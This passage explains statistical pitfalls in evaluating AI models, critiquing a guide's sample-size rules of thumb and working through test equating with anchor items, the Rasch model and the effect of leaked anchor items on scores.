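The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to start with small trial runs, check automated graders against human judgement, and compare early results with published scores in case a provider is serving a degraded model. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 2 to 5 of a benchmark's items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score.

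These numbers are too small for some of the checks. The guide recommends using the exploratory items for the comparison with published scores, but a correctly working model with a true accuracy of 80% would get two or fewer out of five right about 6% of the time. Five items can reveal that a model hardly works, but they are too few to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy. The final share can also be too small. On a 200-item benchmark, it contains only 40 to 60 items, which gives a margin of error of 10 to 12 points at 80% accuracy. The guide does acknowledge that the number of items matters more than the percentage.

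### Putting different tests on one scale

When evaluators replace a test's questions, they have to allow for any change in difficulty. Educational testers do this through *equating*. They include some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both versions and use the results on these to adjust scores for the difficulty of the rest.

For example, model X took last year's test and is no longer available, while model Y took this year's. Both tests included the same 40 anchor items:

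| Model | Anchor items | Other items on its own test |
|---|---|---|
| X, last year's test | 60% | 70% |
| Y, this year's test | 75% | 70% |

The two models have the same score on their own tests, but Y did better on the shared items, so this year's other items must be harder. A common way to calculate the difference is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

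Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. For simplicity, we treat the items within each group as equally hard. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p). On the anchor items, X's odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and Y's are 75/25, or 3. Y's odds should therefore be twice X's on any item.

On last year's other items, X's odds were 70/30, or 2.33. Y's would be twice that, or 4.67, which is a score of about 82%. So a score of 70% on this year's test is equivalent to about 82% on last year's.

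The estimate is rough because each model answered only 40 anchor items. Chance variation on those items alone gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 92% for Y's equivalent score. Testing agencies narrow the interval by using thousands of candidates, but an AI evaluator has far fewer models and so needs more anchor items. The anchor items should also cover the same subjects as the full test. If most of them were algebra questions, a model that had improved only in algebra would distort the scale.

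Equating also assumes that the anchor items have not leaked. If Y is no better than X but has memorised 15 of the 40 anchors, it will get those 15 right and 60% of the other 25, for a total of 75%. The calculation will then put Y's score on last year's questions, which it was never given, at 82%, 12 points above its true score of 70%.

Anchor items are especially likely to leak because evaluators use them more than once. If only a few have leaked, Y will do unexpectedly well on those compared with the rest, and the evaluator can drop them. This check fails when most have leaked, because none will stand out. Evaluators can reduce the risk by linking each year's test to the previous one with a different set of anchors, so no question appears more than twice.
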